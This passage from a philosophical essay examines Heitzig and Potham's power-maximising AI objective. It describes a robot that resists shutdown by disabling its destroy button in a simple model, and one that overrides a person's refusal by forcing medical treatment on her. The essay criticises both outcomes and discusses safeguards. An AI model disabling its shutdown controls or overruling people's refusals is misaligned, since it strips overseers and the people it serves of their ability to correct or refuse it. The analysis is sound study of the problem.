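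Suppose that Ruth would have 1 bit of power in each of the next ten years without treatment. Forced treatment would leave her with none in the first year and 3 bits in each of the other nine. With the experiment's settings of ξ = 1 and η = 1.1, and no discounting, the totals are

$$\text{leave alone: } -10\times2^{-1.1}\approx-4.7$$

$$\text{treat: } -1-9\times2^{-3.3}\approx-1.9$$

Treating her scores higher than leaving her untreated, even though the objective penalises uneven power. Her ability to refuse counts towards the score because staying untreated is one of the goals she might have, but her actual refusal doesn't, because the robot does not estimate which goals people really have.

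Heitzig and Potham answer that the robot would normally follow instructions anyway, since people can achieve more when they can rely on it to obey. It might ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. With a 10 per cent chance of human error and very little discounting, it would act after one order and one confirmation. That seems a sensible way to treat Joan's decision to enter the convent. But the calculation is for a robot whose objective counts only power in the present.

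A robot that also takes Joan's later power into account might not help her enter the convent. Heitzig and Potham say that it would give people the means to harm themselves only if it believed they most probably wouldn't use them. If the convent is hard to leave, entering it is also a lasting loss of power, so the same reasoning seems to apply, and the robot might drive Joan there only if it expected her not to stay.

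People may not be able to refuse the robot itself, either. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot disables the destroy button for most parameter settings. It leaves the pause button working unless it predicts that people would use the buttons too often or lose too much without its help. Heitzig and Potham reply that such effects occur only when they increase total human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. But this assumes that a refusal matters only for its effect on power. If Ruth dismissed a carer for good, we wouldn't let him stay just because he had calculated that she was better off with him.

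### A Kantian objection

Kant held that we must treat the humanity in each person, including her capacity to set ends for herself, always as an end and never merely as a means. A Kantian could object that a robot that forced treatment on Ruth would use her present agency as a means to more agency later. Heitzig and Potham would probably reply that their robot pursues agency for its own sake. But Kant distinguished between ends we bring about and ends that already exist, and he thought a person was the second kind, which we must never act against. A robot that counts Ruth's agency only as an amount to be increased doesn't treat her as an end in this sense.

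They write that a duty to empower others can be defended on deontological as well as consequentialist grounds, and cite the Kantian philosopher Thomas Hill. That supports offering Ruth help, but not forcing it on her.

The objection is stronger when the robot trades one person's agency for other people's. Suppose three people have 1 bit of power each, which is a single choice between two options. With ξ = 1, the robot may take away one person's last choice if this raises the other two to 3 bits each, because the sum inside *U* falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Their published answer is that ξ can protect something like minimal individual rights. In the 2026 version, they prove that no gain to *n* other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking someone's last bit, provided that

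$$n\le2^{\xi}-1$$

Setting ξ to 10 would therefore protect each person against gains to about a thousand others. This is a strong safeguard, but unlike a lexical constraint, it still allows the robot to take away one person's last choice if this stops two others from losing theirs.

Designers could also make refusals binding independently of the score. Prunkl distinguishes AI systems that act as agents from those that people use as tools, and the coding assistant is much closer to a tool. It never learned from refusals, but its suggestions enter the program only if the programmer accepts them. In the study by Ellis and colleagues, people rejected about 92 per cent of its suggestions, and the assistant could not overrule them.
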